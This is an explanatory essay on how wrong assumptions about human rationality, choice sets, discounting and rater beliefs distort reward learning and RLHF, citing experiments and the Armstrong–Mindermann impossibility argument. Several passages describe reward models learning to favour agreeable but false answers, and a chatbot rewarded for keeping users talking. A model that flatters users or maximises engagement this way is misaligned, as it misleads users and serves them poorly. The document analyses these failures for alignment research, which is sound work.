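Even if people are Boltzmann-rational, an algorithm still needs a value for k, their reliability. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of getting this value wrong. Simulated people gave feedback on routes through a grid by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes or stopping a robot partway. One algorithm always assumed k = 1. Another first estimated k from feedback on tasks where it already knew the reward function. When the feedback was very noisy, the second algorithm did much better than the first and almost as well as one that knew the true k.

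Overestimating k did more harm than underestimating it, as a small example shows. Suppose a person prefers A to B by 1 point, and the algorithm must decide between this reward function and its mirror image, in which B is better by 1 point. Each choice of B multiplies the odds in favour of the mirror image by e^k, where k is the value the algorithm assumes, and each choice of A divides them by the same factor. If the person's true k is 1, they choose B 27 per cent of the time, and in about one in eight sets of five choices, they choose B at least three times. An algorithm that assumes k = 1 then rates the mirror image at least 2.7 times as probable as the truth, which a few more choices can correct. If it assumes k = 5, it rates the mirror image at least 148 times as probable.

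Underestimating k makes an algorithm slower to reach a conclusion. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, the true reward function remains among the best explanations whatever value of k the algorithm assumes. They advise researchers who are unsure of k to guess low.

This advice matters less for a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on many comparisons, because it can rescale its scores to make up for a wrong k. The algorithm in these experiments could not rescale rewards freely, because it chose from 1,000 fixed reward functions.

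Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases, for whom no value of k is correct. Estimating k reduced the error for short-sighted people and for people who judge an experience by its most intense moment, but not for optimists. Even where estimating k helped, the algorithm often did much worse than one with the correct model of the bias.

Extreme short-sightedness produced the most worrying result. The algorithm did worse than one that knew about the bias, even though the Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour closely and the estimated k was nearly the same across tasks, which would normally reassure a researcher. It did worse because almost every candidate reward function fitted equally well, since people who care only about their next step behave in much the same way whatever lies further on. A good fit to behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has found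 the right reward function.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small study in which seven real people steered through a grid with slippery controls. Estimating k improved what the algorithm learned from their steering. It made little difference when people compared routes, which they did almost perfectly. Comparing two finished routes is easier than producing a good one, which is encouraging for RLHF, but judging a medical answer can be much harder than judging a route on a grid.

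### Options that people never considered

An algorithm can also be wrong about which options a person chose from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

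Freedman and colleagues simulated a robot learning from people who chose the best route they knew of across grids containing lava. They sorted the robot's errors into five classes, according to how its list of options differed from the person's and whether the person's list included the best route. The median loss was zero in every class, because the robot's mistaken beliefs usually led it to a route as good as the one it would have taken with the correct list.

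The average loss depended strongly on the class. It was highest, at about 2.1 points, when the person did not know of the best route and each list contained routes missing from the other. The largest loss was 24.7 points, in a world where reaching the goal was worth 2. In cases like this, the robot can learn the opposite of the person's preferences. For example, a person who knows only two terrible routes picks the one with slightly less lava. If every other route on the robot's list is shorter and has less lava, the robot infers that the person likes long routes and lava.

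RLHF mostly avoids this error because the developers choose the two answers that the rater sees. The error can still occur if the rater stops reading one of them halfway. The risk is greater with other kinds of feedback. When users rewrite a chatbot's answer, for instance, the developer has to guess which other versions they considered. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because this makes the most harmful class of error less likely.

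### Which wrong models are tolerable?

Experiments can test only a few biases at a time. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for exact conditions under which a wrong model still leads to the right reward function. They study three common assumptions about the observed person: perfect rationality, Boltzmann rationality, and a variant of Boltzmann rationality in which the person also prefers to keep their behaviour varied, and so avoids plans that a single slip would ruin.

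All three assumptions tolerate some errors. For example, a wrong value of k is harmless if the algorithm has the person's whole policy, because the error only rescales the reward function. But Skalse and Abate prove that even a small error in the assumed discount factor, or in the assumptions about how actions lead to outcomes, can produce a very large error in the learned reward.

The discount factor has this effect because people apply it again at every step. Suppose someone is indifferent between 1 point now and a larger reward in 50 steps. If their discount factor is 0.95, the later reward must be about 13 points. An algorithm that assumes 0.99 will estimate it at about 1.7 points. The two discount factors differ by only 4 per cent, but the algorithm underestimates the later reward by a factor of nearly eight.

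People act on what they believe their actions will lead to, so their mistaken beliefs can mislead an algorithm that learns from their choices. If someone walks to a shop without knowing that it has closed, an algorithm that assumes they knew will conclude that they like visiting closed shops. Similarly, if a rater who wants to get well prefers a false medical answer because they think the treatment works, a reward model that ignores this mistaken belief learns a preference for the false answer.

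Skalse and Abate add that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of misspecification. How much this matters depends on the algorithm's purpose. An algorithm can imitate a person using the wrong reward function, as long as that function produces the right behaviour, but it needs the right reward function to find better ways of getting what the person wants. RLHF is closer to the second case, because it searches for answers that score higher than any the raters have seen.

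### Learning the planner from data

If every hand-written model of human choice is wrong in some way, one alternative is to learn the model from data along with the reward. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They modelled a person's planning with a differentiable planner, which machine learning can adjust in small steps until its output matches the person's behaviour.

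Learning the planner could give a more accurate reward function than assuming the wrong planner. But a differentiable planner only approximates exact planning, and the resulting errors were much larger than the gain. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, algorithms would need to combine flexible learning with what researchers already know about human biases.

Neural networks have improved greatly since 2019, so the approximation may be much less of an obstacle today, but the no-free-lunch theorem would still apply. A network that learns the planner and the reward function together from one record of behaviour can settle on the greedy pair, which treats every action as what the person wanted. Skalse and Abate note that Shah and colleagues instead learned the two in separate steps. Learning the planner first requires information beyond the behaviour, such as known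 reward functions for some tasks, or an assumption that people are close to rational.

Ghosal and colleagues needed the same kind of help to estimate just one number. Their method works only if people pursue a reward function the experimenter has given them, and they concede that this will be difficult in some settings. An experimenter can do this easily enough for an arithmetic problem, where everyone agrees on the right answer, but would find it much harder to tell a rater how much warmth to want in a reply about a bereavement.

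### What people judge when they compare

In the experiments closest to RLHF, people compare two stretches of behaviour. Most algorithms that learn from such comparisons assume that people add up the rewards in each stretch and tend to prefer the higher total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge the quality of the decisions and prefer the stretch with less regret, meaning the one that falls less far short of the best possible behaviour from its starting point.

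A person might compare two short clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the second, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, because the scrape reduces the second clip's reward and the crash in the first has not happened yet. Most people would surely prefer the second clip.

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on 50 people recruited online, who compared short drives by a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. The researchers told participants that reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step along the road cost $1 or $2. They therefore knew the true reward function, provided that people adopted it. They excluded anyone who scored poorly on a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons.

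The regret model predicted people's choices better, giving the choice people made a typical probability of about 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the total-reward model and 50 per cent for guessing. It also led to a nearly perfect delivery route more often when there were fewer than about 100 comparisons, but with about 180 or more, both models always led to one. A model that describes people less accurately can therefore still lead to good decisions with enough data.

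However, Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the total-reward model's performance. Without that batch, the model did worse than driving at random.

They also prove that the regret model can identify the best behaviour from unlimited comparisons, while the total-reward model sometimes cannot. If every step loses the van 1 point, it should reach its destination quickly. If we add 2 points to every step, each step earns 1 point and the van should never arrive. When two clips have the same length, this change adds the same amount to both totals, so the total-reward model predicts the same choices before and after.

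The two models differ little for a chatbot that answers one question at a time. Knox and colleagues show that they agree when both stretches start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events, which is roughly what happens when a rater compares two complete answers to one prompt. But if developers trained a chatbot to maximise its total score over a longer conversation, a higher zero point would reward it for keeping the user talking, and comparisons of single answers would not show where the zero point should be.

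### Beliefs about the system in training

Raters' choices may also depend on what they think the system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, but much worse if it sometimes swerves.

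To test whether such beliefs affect ratings, they showed one group of people a video of a self-driving car behaving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each pairing a faster drive with a more cautious one. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group.

People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crashes was about 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video, and the analysis included only answers given with extremely high confidence. This is reasonable evidence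 that beliefs about a system can shift ratings, but weak evidence of how much they shift them in ordinary labelling.

Dandekar and colleagues then simulated the consequences on a grid with cliffs. The agent moved at random some of the time, and the simulated raters made their own assumption about how often it did so. The table shows the trained agent's average return.

| Random moves raters assumed | Actual 0% | Actual 10% | Actual 30% | Actual 50% |
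|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

In a simple simulation, when the agent was very unreliable, raters who knew this produced the best results, because raters who assumed it had perfect control taught it to walk too close to the cliffs. But when 10 per cent of its moves were random, the agent did better with raters who wrongly assumed that it never slipped.

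### From grids to chatbots

None of these experiments trained a language model, so they don't measure how large the errors are in a chatbot's reward model. The researchers chose which biases to simulate and how strong to make them, so the results don't show how often real raters have them. Many of the simulated biases also affect planning over many steps, which a rater comparing two finished answers doesn't have to do. Short-sightedness still matters, though, when an answer's value depends on what happens later. For example, a student with a deadline may prefer a finished essay to an explanation that would help them write the next one.

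In Horter and colleagues' main tests on text, most of the choices were biased, and a standard Bradley–Terry model fitted to them would score the wrong answer about 1.1 points above the right one. The size of that error depends on the share of biased choices the researchers built into the data, but the wrong answer would score higher whenever most choices are biased.

Small errors in the learned reward may matter more for chatbots than they did for Freedman and colleagues' robot on the grids. The robot usually lost nothing because a slightly wrong reward function often has the same best route as the right one. But after RLHF, even a small error in the scores changes how often a model gives each answer, as the flu example showed.

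## Does wide agreement about other people's intentions supply the missing assumption?

People constantly work out what others want, and they usually get it right. A waiter who finds a wallet on a table runs after the customer because he assumes it was left by mistake, not as a tip. Neighbours, colleagues and courts rely on the same skill, and most people agree about who is being irrational. A sceptic can therefore accept the no-free-lunch theorem but deny that it matters, because every rater already has a workable theory of human error, and developers who train on raters' judgements get the missing assumption without having to specify it themselves.

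The sceptic can add that, in everyday life, people correct those who misread their intentions. If the waiter had kept the wallet, the customer would have come back angry. Strictly, the theorem applies to this evidence too. Anger is also behaviour, so the waiter needs an assumption to read it as a sign that the customer wanted the wallet. But nobody seriously doubts that assumption, and the sceptic's argument only requires people to share it.

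### Assumptions that people share

Armstrong grants much of this in *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, a blog post about what the theorem means for programmers. He points out that the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. People could not have reached their agreed readings from behaviour alone, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong attributes these shared assumptions to evolution, which gave people similar mental equipment. Programmers may therefore use their own assumptions to judge what users want, and they may have no other way until somebody solves the general problem.

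Both sides think that shared assumptions exist and that developers should use them, but they disagree about what people's agreement about each other's intentions proves. The sceptic takes it as a sign that people have detected something real, since they predict each other so well. Armstrong thinks people predict each other well because they use related mental processes to understand their own goals and to anticipate what others will do, so the sensible interpretation of someone's behaviour is the easiest one for a human to predict from. An observer without those processes could predict every action just as well while concluding that people are always perfectly rational.

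A reader of the post objected that suffering feels bad, and that this is a fact about people rather than an interpretation of them. On this view, someone who pursues good things clumsily may differ physically from someone who pursues bad things backwards, even if they act alike. Armstrong replied that attributing a preference to somebody is always an interpretation. If the reader is right, we can discard the reversed decomposition, which few people took seriously anyway. But knowing that suffering feels bad doesn't help us decide whether a rater's liking for flattery is a preference or a weakness.

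### Three ways of selling chocolate

Armstrong illustrates the shared assumptions with three ways of selling chocolate. The first is the experiment with social security numbers, in which buyers considered paying the amount given by their last two digits before they named a price. The digits shifted the prices they named, an effect known as anchoring, and almost everyone who hears about it calls it a bias. In the second, buyers offer less to a very rude seller than to a polite one. Armstrong expects people to disagree about whether this is a bias, because rudeness doesn't change the chocolate but many would think it reasonable to respond to it. In the third, buyers pay more for a delicious batch than for a disgusting one, and hardly anyone would call that a bias. The last two cases are thought experiments, so the verdicts on them are Armstrong's guesses, though plausible ones.

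In all three cases, one detail changes and the price changes with it. In the notation used earlier for raters, people assign the effect of taste to the preference, u, and the effect of the digits to the bias, b, but they disagree about how to divide the effect of rudeness between the two. The prices alone give no reason to choose one of these assignments over another.

But knowing that anchoring is a bias does not protect people from it. Many readers who smile at the first group of buyers would probably have named similar prices. RLHF raters are in the buyers' position, because they make choices rather than judge whether somebody else chose well. Even if they know that flattery sways people, their choices will still reflect its effect, and a dataset of those choices won't include what they know about the bias.

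### Where programmers' assumptions enter

Armstrong's other example is a social network that wants to show less clickbait, posts that people tend to click on but would not, in the end, want to see. The programmers choose some examples and train a neural network to find other posts that people engage with in the same way. They label the clear cases among those posts, retrain the network and repeat. Once the network works well, they release it, audit some of its decisions and inspect its inner workings for features that look like errors.

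Each step depends on the programmers recognising clickbait when they see it. Programmers who build a dog detector make similar choices, but "dog" has a fairly objective definition. A post counts as clickbait only if its readers would rather not have seen it, and their clicks can't show that. A programmer who removes a feature because it is obviously a mistake may think of this as debugging, but they are deciding what readers want. Armstrong considers this acceptable if programmers realise they are doing it, because they can then watch for cases where users' assumptions differ from their own.

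Developers make the same kind of choice when they clean preference data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, removed 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other behaviour the researchers considered abnormal. These exclusions are sensible, but excluding abnormal behaviour relies on an idea of how a normal rater behaves.

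### How well people read goals

Psychologists have studied the shared assumptions directly. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed people animations of a figure, described as an intelligent alien, moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused at various points, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

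The researchers compared these ratings with an inverse-planning model, which assumes that the figure usually takes an efficient route, with some random errors, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the route. The best version allowed the figure to change its goal midway, and its predictions correlated at 0.97 with the average human rating. A crude rule based only on recent movements reached 0.96, so most of the animations were easy to interpret. The model and the rule differed when the figure walked around a wall that had a gap in it and reached a point where its last few steps fitted two goals equally well. People remembered that it had ignored the gap, which would have been a shortcut to one of the goals, and rated the other goal nearly twice as likely.

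These results support Armstrong's claim that people interpret behaviour with a common assumption, and they suggest the assumption is that others pursue their goals fairly efficiently. It also appears early in life. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum cite experiments in which infants between six and twelve months old expected a moving shape to take an efficient route to its goal even after the obstacles changed.

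People can apply the assumption to goals they cannot see. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed observers a student walking past a Korean food truck to look behind a building, finding a Lebanese truck there, and returning to the Korean one. Observers inferred that he had hoped for a third, Mexican truck. Across seven types of scenario, a model of a rational agent with incomplete information matched their average ratings of the student's desires with a correlation of 0.97. But the researchers excluded from their analysis five of the 78 scenarios, in which the student's behaviour did not fit a rational agent. Observers most need a theory of mistakes in those cases.

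*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin et al., 2021) fills part of this gap. In one of its puzzles, an agent wants a red gem behind two locked doors but uses its only key on the first door instead of collecting more keys first. Participants recognised that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as it opened that door, although they could see that it would now fail. A Boltzmann-rational model instead shifted towards inferring that the agent wanted a yellow gem, the only one it could still reach. People therefore interpret each other's mistakes with a richer theory of error than the one used for raters in RLHF.

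The researchers knew the agents' goals in these puzzles because they had written them, and they had designed the mistakes to look like mistakes. Participants did well partly because they shared the designers' assumptions. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) first tested people's predictions about artificial agents whose preferences the researchers had fixed in advance. For human choosers, whose true preferences are unknown, it searched 526 candidate utility functions for the one that best captured how people choose and how they predict others' choices. Success there means predicting what somebody will do, and any decomposition compatible with that behavior can predict it equally well.

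Observers also use evidence that a preference dataset usually lacks, such as how long a person hesitated before choosing. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) studied how people infer a player's goals in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Participants relied mostly on the player's moves, but when the moves revealed little, they also considered timing and whether a goal was achievable.

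### Where the readings diverge

Armstrong and Mindermann's comparison of American and Indian judgements comes from a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller. She attributed the difference to contrasting ideas of what a person is, rather than to what people knew or how well they reasoned. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people are partly blind to their own biases, and that researchers discovered many biases only recently, which would be odd if everyone could recognise biases intuitively.

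The Allais paradox shows how deep the disagreement can be. In its usual form, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

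No way of valuing the prizes makes both choices maximise expected value. Let winning nothing be worth 0, $1 million be worth v and $5 million be worth w. The first choice implies v > 0.10w + 0.89v, or 0.11v > 0.10w. The second implies 0.10w > 0.11v. An observer has to decide whether people who make both choices are making a mistake or place a special value on certainty. Armstrong and Mindermann report that when Slovic and Tversky put the problem to people in 1974, those people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

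### How often raters agree

RLHF raters agree much less often than people do in the chocolate cases, where agreement is nearly unanimous. *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data automatically, reports that human annotators agreed nearly 80 per cent of the time when they could choose either answer or a tie. It describes this as high compared with its reference range of 60 to 75 per cent. Agreement also varies greatly between questions. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven raters judged 23 pairs of answers, and their agreement on a pair ranged from 40 to 100 per cent, although the researchers had picked most of the pairs because language models disagreed about them.

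Raters do not always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated some of their judgements three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Where they had originally called one answer only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 comparisons, or about 59 per cent, not far from the 50 per cent expected by chance.

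High agreement, for its part, can be an accident of the question. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

For one question in *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed 97.75 per cent of the time. But each annotator gave the same verdict to nearly every item, so the agreement expected by chance was 97.77 per cent, and kappa was −0.01. When the annotators selected every acceptable reply in a situation, their selections matched exactly in 62 per cent of cases.

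Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for raters who contradicted themselves. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if one person scored two similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. This happened in 19.9 per cent of pairs in PRISM and 35.7 per cent in PluriHarms. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

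The PluriHarms figure probably exaggerates the problem. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. In the three pairs with equivalent meanings, about 29 per cent of ratings differed by more than 15 points, which is still a lot.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters judged prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The scale itself may explain part of these results, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether removing the most inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

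### What agreement can show

Psychologists distinguish a reliable measurement, which gives the same result when repeated, from a valid one, which measures what it is supposed to. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This rater will pass every test of consistency, even if the developers wanted to measure something else. Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability in this same sense.

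Suppose that 101 raters compare two answers, one of which is better, and that each rater errs 40 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time, which is why developers collect several judgements when they can. But if a shared bias, such as a weakness for confident prose, leads each rater to err 60 per cent of the time, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

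| Number of raters | Majority wrong if each errs 40% of the time | Majority wrong if each errs 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

Agreement rates don't show whether raters usually pick the better answer or usually pick the worse one. If each rater independently picks the better answer with probability q, two raters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 52 per cent whether q is 0.6 or 0.4. Agreement of 80 per cent, close to the figure in *TaP*, is consistent with raters picking the better answer 89 per cent of the time or only 11 per cent.

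Raters are unlikely to choose the worse answer nine times out of ten across a whole dataset. But if they do so on one question in ten, where they share a strong bias, and choose the better answer 89 per cent of the time on the rest, two raters will agree about 80 per cent of the time on every question. A developer who discards questions with low agreement will then keep all the bad ones. The language models that labelled data for *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90 per cent of the time, which may mean that they are more accurate than people or that they have more errors in common.

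Agreement and accuracy can improve together. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023), observers judged a team's goal more accurately and differed less from one another when they heard the team's instructions as well as seeing its actions. The researchers could tell that greater agreement came with greater accuracy because they knew the true goal.

### Errors that people would endorse

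A defender of agreement can object to the word "wrong" in these calculations. If everybody would stand by a judgement after careful thought, it is hard to say what makes it an error. This objection is convincing for some judgements. If all the chocolate buyers still wanted to pay the rude seller less after reflection, it would be strange to insist that they really wanted to pay both sellers the same.

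RLHF comparisons, however, record what raters choose during a labelling task, which may differ from what they would endorse later. Most of the raters who preferred the agreeable answer about antibiotics and flu would disown that choice if they learned the answer was false. Anyone defending their vote would have to appeal instead to what the raters would say after reflection, which the dataset doesn't contain.

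Reflection can also fail to correct a mistake when nobody has the relevant facts. For centuries physicians bled patients with fevers, and many of those patients would have defended the treatment after long thought. They wanted to get well, so the treatment was usually a mistake by their own standard, however many people endorsed it.

Someone also has to decide what counts as reflection. The philosopher John Rawls proposed adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together, which he called reflective equilibrium. Armstrong and Mindermann describe such proposals as underdefined and disputed. People changed their answers to the Allais problem after hearing one argument, and a different argument might have changed them back. The order of the questions can also change how people judge their own values. A developer who chooses the arguments, their order and the stopping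 point is therefore making a normative assumption that did not come from the comparisons, although many people would accept it and it is much better than trusting first impressions.

### Unfamiliar situations

Armstrong predicts that shared assumptions will fail when programmers extend them to unfamiliar situations. He thinks human ideas about preference are a patchwork of evolved habits rather than a single natural category, so a system that learned them from familiar cases will behave badly in new ones. Programmers will have to correct it with further assumptions each time the situation changes.

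One small study fits this pattern. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) reports that the inverse-planning model described how people interpreted an agent's intentions well in simple mazes, but became less accurate as tasks grew more complex. The researchers corrected this by adding another assumption, that people favour interpretations in which the agent's plan is easy to predict. Drawing on decades of psychological research, Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that people facing a new kind of question often construct a preference on the spot from whatever is salient. In such cases there may be no settled preference for a shared assumption to reveal.

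Researchers could test Armstrong's account by training a classifier on people's judgments about whether actions in familiar settings, such as shopping, are mistakes or reflect preferences. They could then measure how much its accuracy drops in settings that few people have experienced, such as lifelong friendships with chatbots. Most classifiers do worse on new material, so the researchers would need to compare this drop with the drop for a dog detector shown unusual breeds. If Armstrong is right, the drop should be larger for preferences, though the researchers would have to match the two tests for difficulty.

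They should also ask several people to judge each new case, then ask them again a week later. If people agree with one another but the classifier fails, their shared assumptions cover cases that the classifier's version of those assumptions does not, and more data may help. If people disagree, or reverse their own answers, the classifier has no shared judgment to learn. Testing Armstrong's claim about endless patching requires a sequence of unfamiliar settings. The claim would be wrong if corrections made for one setting also fixed most of the errors in the next.

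## Do the priors of a pretrained model make the problem harmless?

A learner's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to different explanations before it sees any data. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a preference for short programs is not a good enough prior for finding out what a person wants. Some critics reply that simplicity may work. Others point out that developers build a chatbot's reward model from a network already trained on a vast amount of human writing, much of it about what people want and where they go wrong, so its prior is not a preference for short programs.

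### Is the sensible explanation also the shortest?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, debated the simplicity argument with Armstrong online. He accepted that the degenerate pairs are short but denied that the sensible pair has to be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann made each degenerate pair by adding a few lines to a program for the person's policy. Nobody knows what the shortest program for a human policy looks like, and Kokotajlo suggested that it might work by applying a sensible planner to a sensible reward function. The degenerate pairs would then contain the sensible pair, so a search that started with the shortest programs would find the sensible pair first. He called this the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, after Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simple explanations. He thought Armstrong and Mindermann had not ruled the hypothesis out, though he did not believe it himself.

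Whether the usual simplicity prior favors the sensible pair or the indifferent pair for a man depends on how the shortest program for his policy works, and nobody has seen that program. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits, and turning it into the indifferent pair takes another 20. If the program already runs a sensible planner on a sensible reward function, separating the two might add only 5 bits, and the sensible pair would be 2^15, or about 33,000, times as probable as the indifferent one. But if the program works in some other way and the sensible pair needs 200 extra bits, the indifferent pair is 2^180 times as probable.

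Kokotajlo also thought the argument would undermine Occam's razor everywhere. Physicists explain events by laws acting on initial conditions. Someone with a complete record of events could write a degenerate "law" that outputs the record whatever the initial conditions, and this law would be hardly longer than the shortest program that outputs the record. Yet most people trust simplicity in physics. The choice between theories matters in physics too, because physicists want to know what would have happened in other circumstances. Kokotajlo's example was whether anyone would have launched nuclear missiles if the launch codes had appeared on the internet.

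Armstrong answered that the sensible pair contains information that the policy lacks. A planner and a reward function together let one calculate how far each of a person's actions falls short of the best one available. This shortfall is always zero for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and always the same for the anti-greedy pair. It is complicated for the sensible pair, because anchoring has to count as a bias and paying more for better chocolate does not. Armstrong compared the pairs to compressed files. A file that unpacks into two detailed pictures must be larger than a file that unpacks into one of them, unless the second picture is easy to derive from the first.

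Kokotajlo objected that this argument assumes what Armstrong needed to prove. If the shortest program for the policy already contains the sensible pair, specifying the biases adds almost no length. Armstrong conceded that there might be a simple way to infer bias from behaviour, but he took the failure to find one as evidence against it. That evidence is weak, because nobody has found a short program for human behaviour of any kind. Kokotajlo was right that the argument for the sensible pair's complexity has a gap, but he gave no reason to think that the sensible pair is the shortest.

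Even if it is, the reversed pair remains a problem. If the two minus signs add 2 bits, the simplicity prior makes the reversed pair a quarter as probable as the sensible one, which is high for the claim that a man wants the opposite of what he seems to want. Kokotajlo replied that any theory in any field has a twin with two cancelling reversals, and that scientists don't worry about it. An engineer can ignore a twin that makes the same predictions, such as a theory in which invisible angels mimic general relativity, but a machine that acts on the reward function can't, because the reversed function calls for the opposite actions.

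Looking inside the agent may not help with this ambiguity. A reader of *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* imagined a chess program that picks the move with the highest score. A second program flips the sign of each score and picks the lowest, and runs on a computer that stores positive and negative numbers the other way round. The same wires carry the same signals in both machines, so even a complete wiring diagram would fit both descriptions.

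Kokotajlo gave another example that is closer to the problem in RLHF. Someone says they care about the poor but gives little, and gives it conspicuously and to ineffective causes. They may want to help but have a long list of failings, or they may just want to look caring. The second explanation is shorter and fits equally well. The same reasoning applies to raters who say they want accurate answers but vote for agreeable ones. Supposing that they like agreement is simpler than supposing that they want the truth and that a bias overrides this wish, so a preference for simplicity would support the assumption that standard RLHF already makes.

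### Assuming that people are roughly competent

Another reader of Armstrong's post proposed, as a compromise, that a learner assume human values are simple and people are fairly good at achieving them. It could measure how good by ranking every action open to a person according to the proposed values and checking how high the person's real actions rank. The reader expected the resulting values only to correlate with the right ones. A machine that pursued the learned values might keep people as drugged brains in vats, which is terrible but closer to what people want than a universe of paperclips.

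Armstrong disagreed. He thought that assuming simple values pushes a learner towards concluding that people have no preferences, and that combining simple planners with random error would produce values the reader would find meaningless. He said a proper account of human limitations would work, but whoever wrote it would already have done the hard part. He tried to think of a way to test the disagreement but did not propose one.

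The reader's two assumptions exclude most of the degenerate pairs. Competence rules out the reversed and anti-greedy pairs, in which people nearly always choose badly. Simple values rule out the greedy pair, because its reward function contains the entire policy. RLHF also assumes that people usually choose the better option, and it has produced useful chatbots, so Armstrong's prediction of meaningless values looks too pessimistic for ordinary questions. However, this success doesn't test the assumption on its own, since RLHF also relies on a pretrained network and on a penalty for diverging from it.

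But a prior that people usually choose well does not identify which of their choices are mistakes. Someone who votes for a false but agreeable answer about flu may choose well on almost every other question, and a learner with this prior will count the vote as a preference for the false answer. A machine that maximises values correlated with the right ones can also go badly wrong, as in the reader's example of brains in vats.

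### What a pretrained network already knows

Armstrong told Kokotajlo that dividing behaviour into preferences and mistakes is simple for anyone who already has a human theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want. He thought it was very complex without one, and that people underestimate the difficulty because they cannot switch theirs off. He said that two bits of information would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but that other, nearly degenerate pairs would take their place. A programmer who kept excluding them would end up specifying the sensible pair by hand.

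Pretraining might spare programmers that work. Novels, advice columns and court reports are full of people who wanted one thing and foolishly did another. A network that predicts such text well has to learn how writers distinguish what people want from what they do. That would give it something like the theory of mind that Armstrong thought a learner needed, and the sensible explanation of the coffee drinker might take only a few extra bits to specify. Almost nobody writes about a man who wants nothing, or who wants the opposite of everything he pursues, so this is a good reply to the theorem's most bizarre examples.

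The prior has an unusually large influence here, however, because comparisons cannot correct it. The raters in the flu example might be swayed by agreement, or they might simply like the agreeable answer better. Both explanations predict the same votes, so a learner that initially assigns the first nine times the probability of the second will still do so after a million comparisons. That is fine if the prior is right, but if it is wrong, the comparisons will never reveal the error.

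Standard training also doesn't train a reward model to correct for the biases it knows about. The Bradley–Terry loss falls when the model predicts raters' votes correctly. If the model has learned in pretraining that people enjoy agreement, this helps it predict votes for agreeable answers, so it learns to score those answers higher. Pretrained knowledge of human weaknesses could therefore help a reward model reproduce them. To use that knowledge against the bias, a developer has to change the training procedure. Horter and colleagues did this by asking a language model which choices looked biased and giving those choices less influence.

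### Learning a judgement and adopting it

What people consider a mistake is an empirical question. A developer can ask a language model whether most people regard anchoring as a bias, then check its answer with a survey. But using that answer to decide which choices a reward model should discount requires the normative assumption that the common judgement is the right standard for this purpose.

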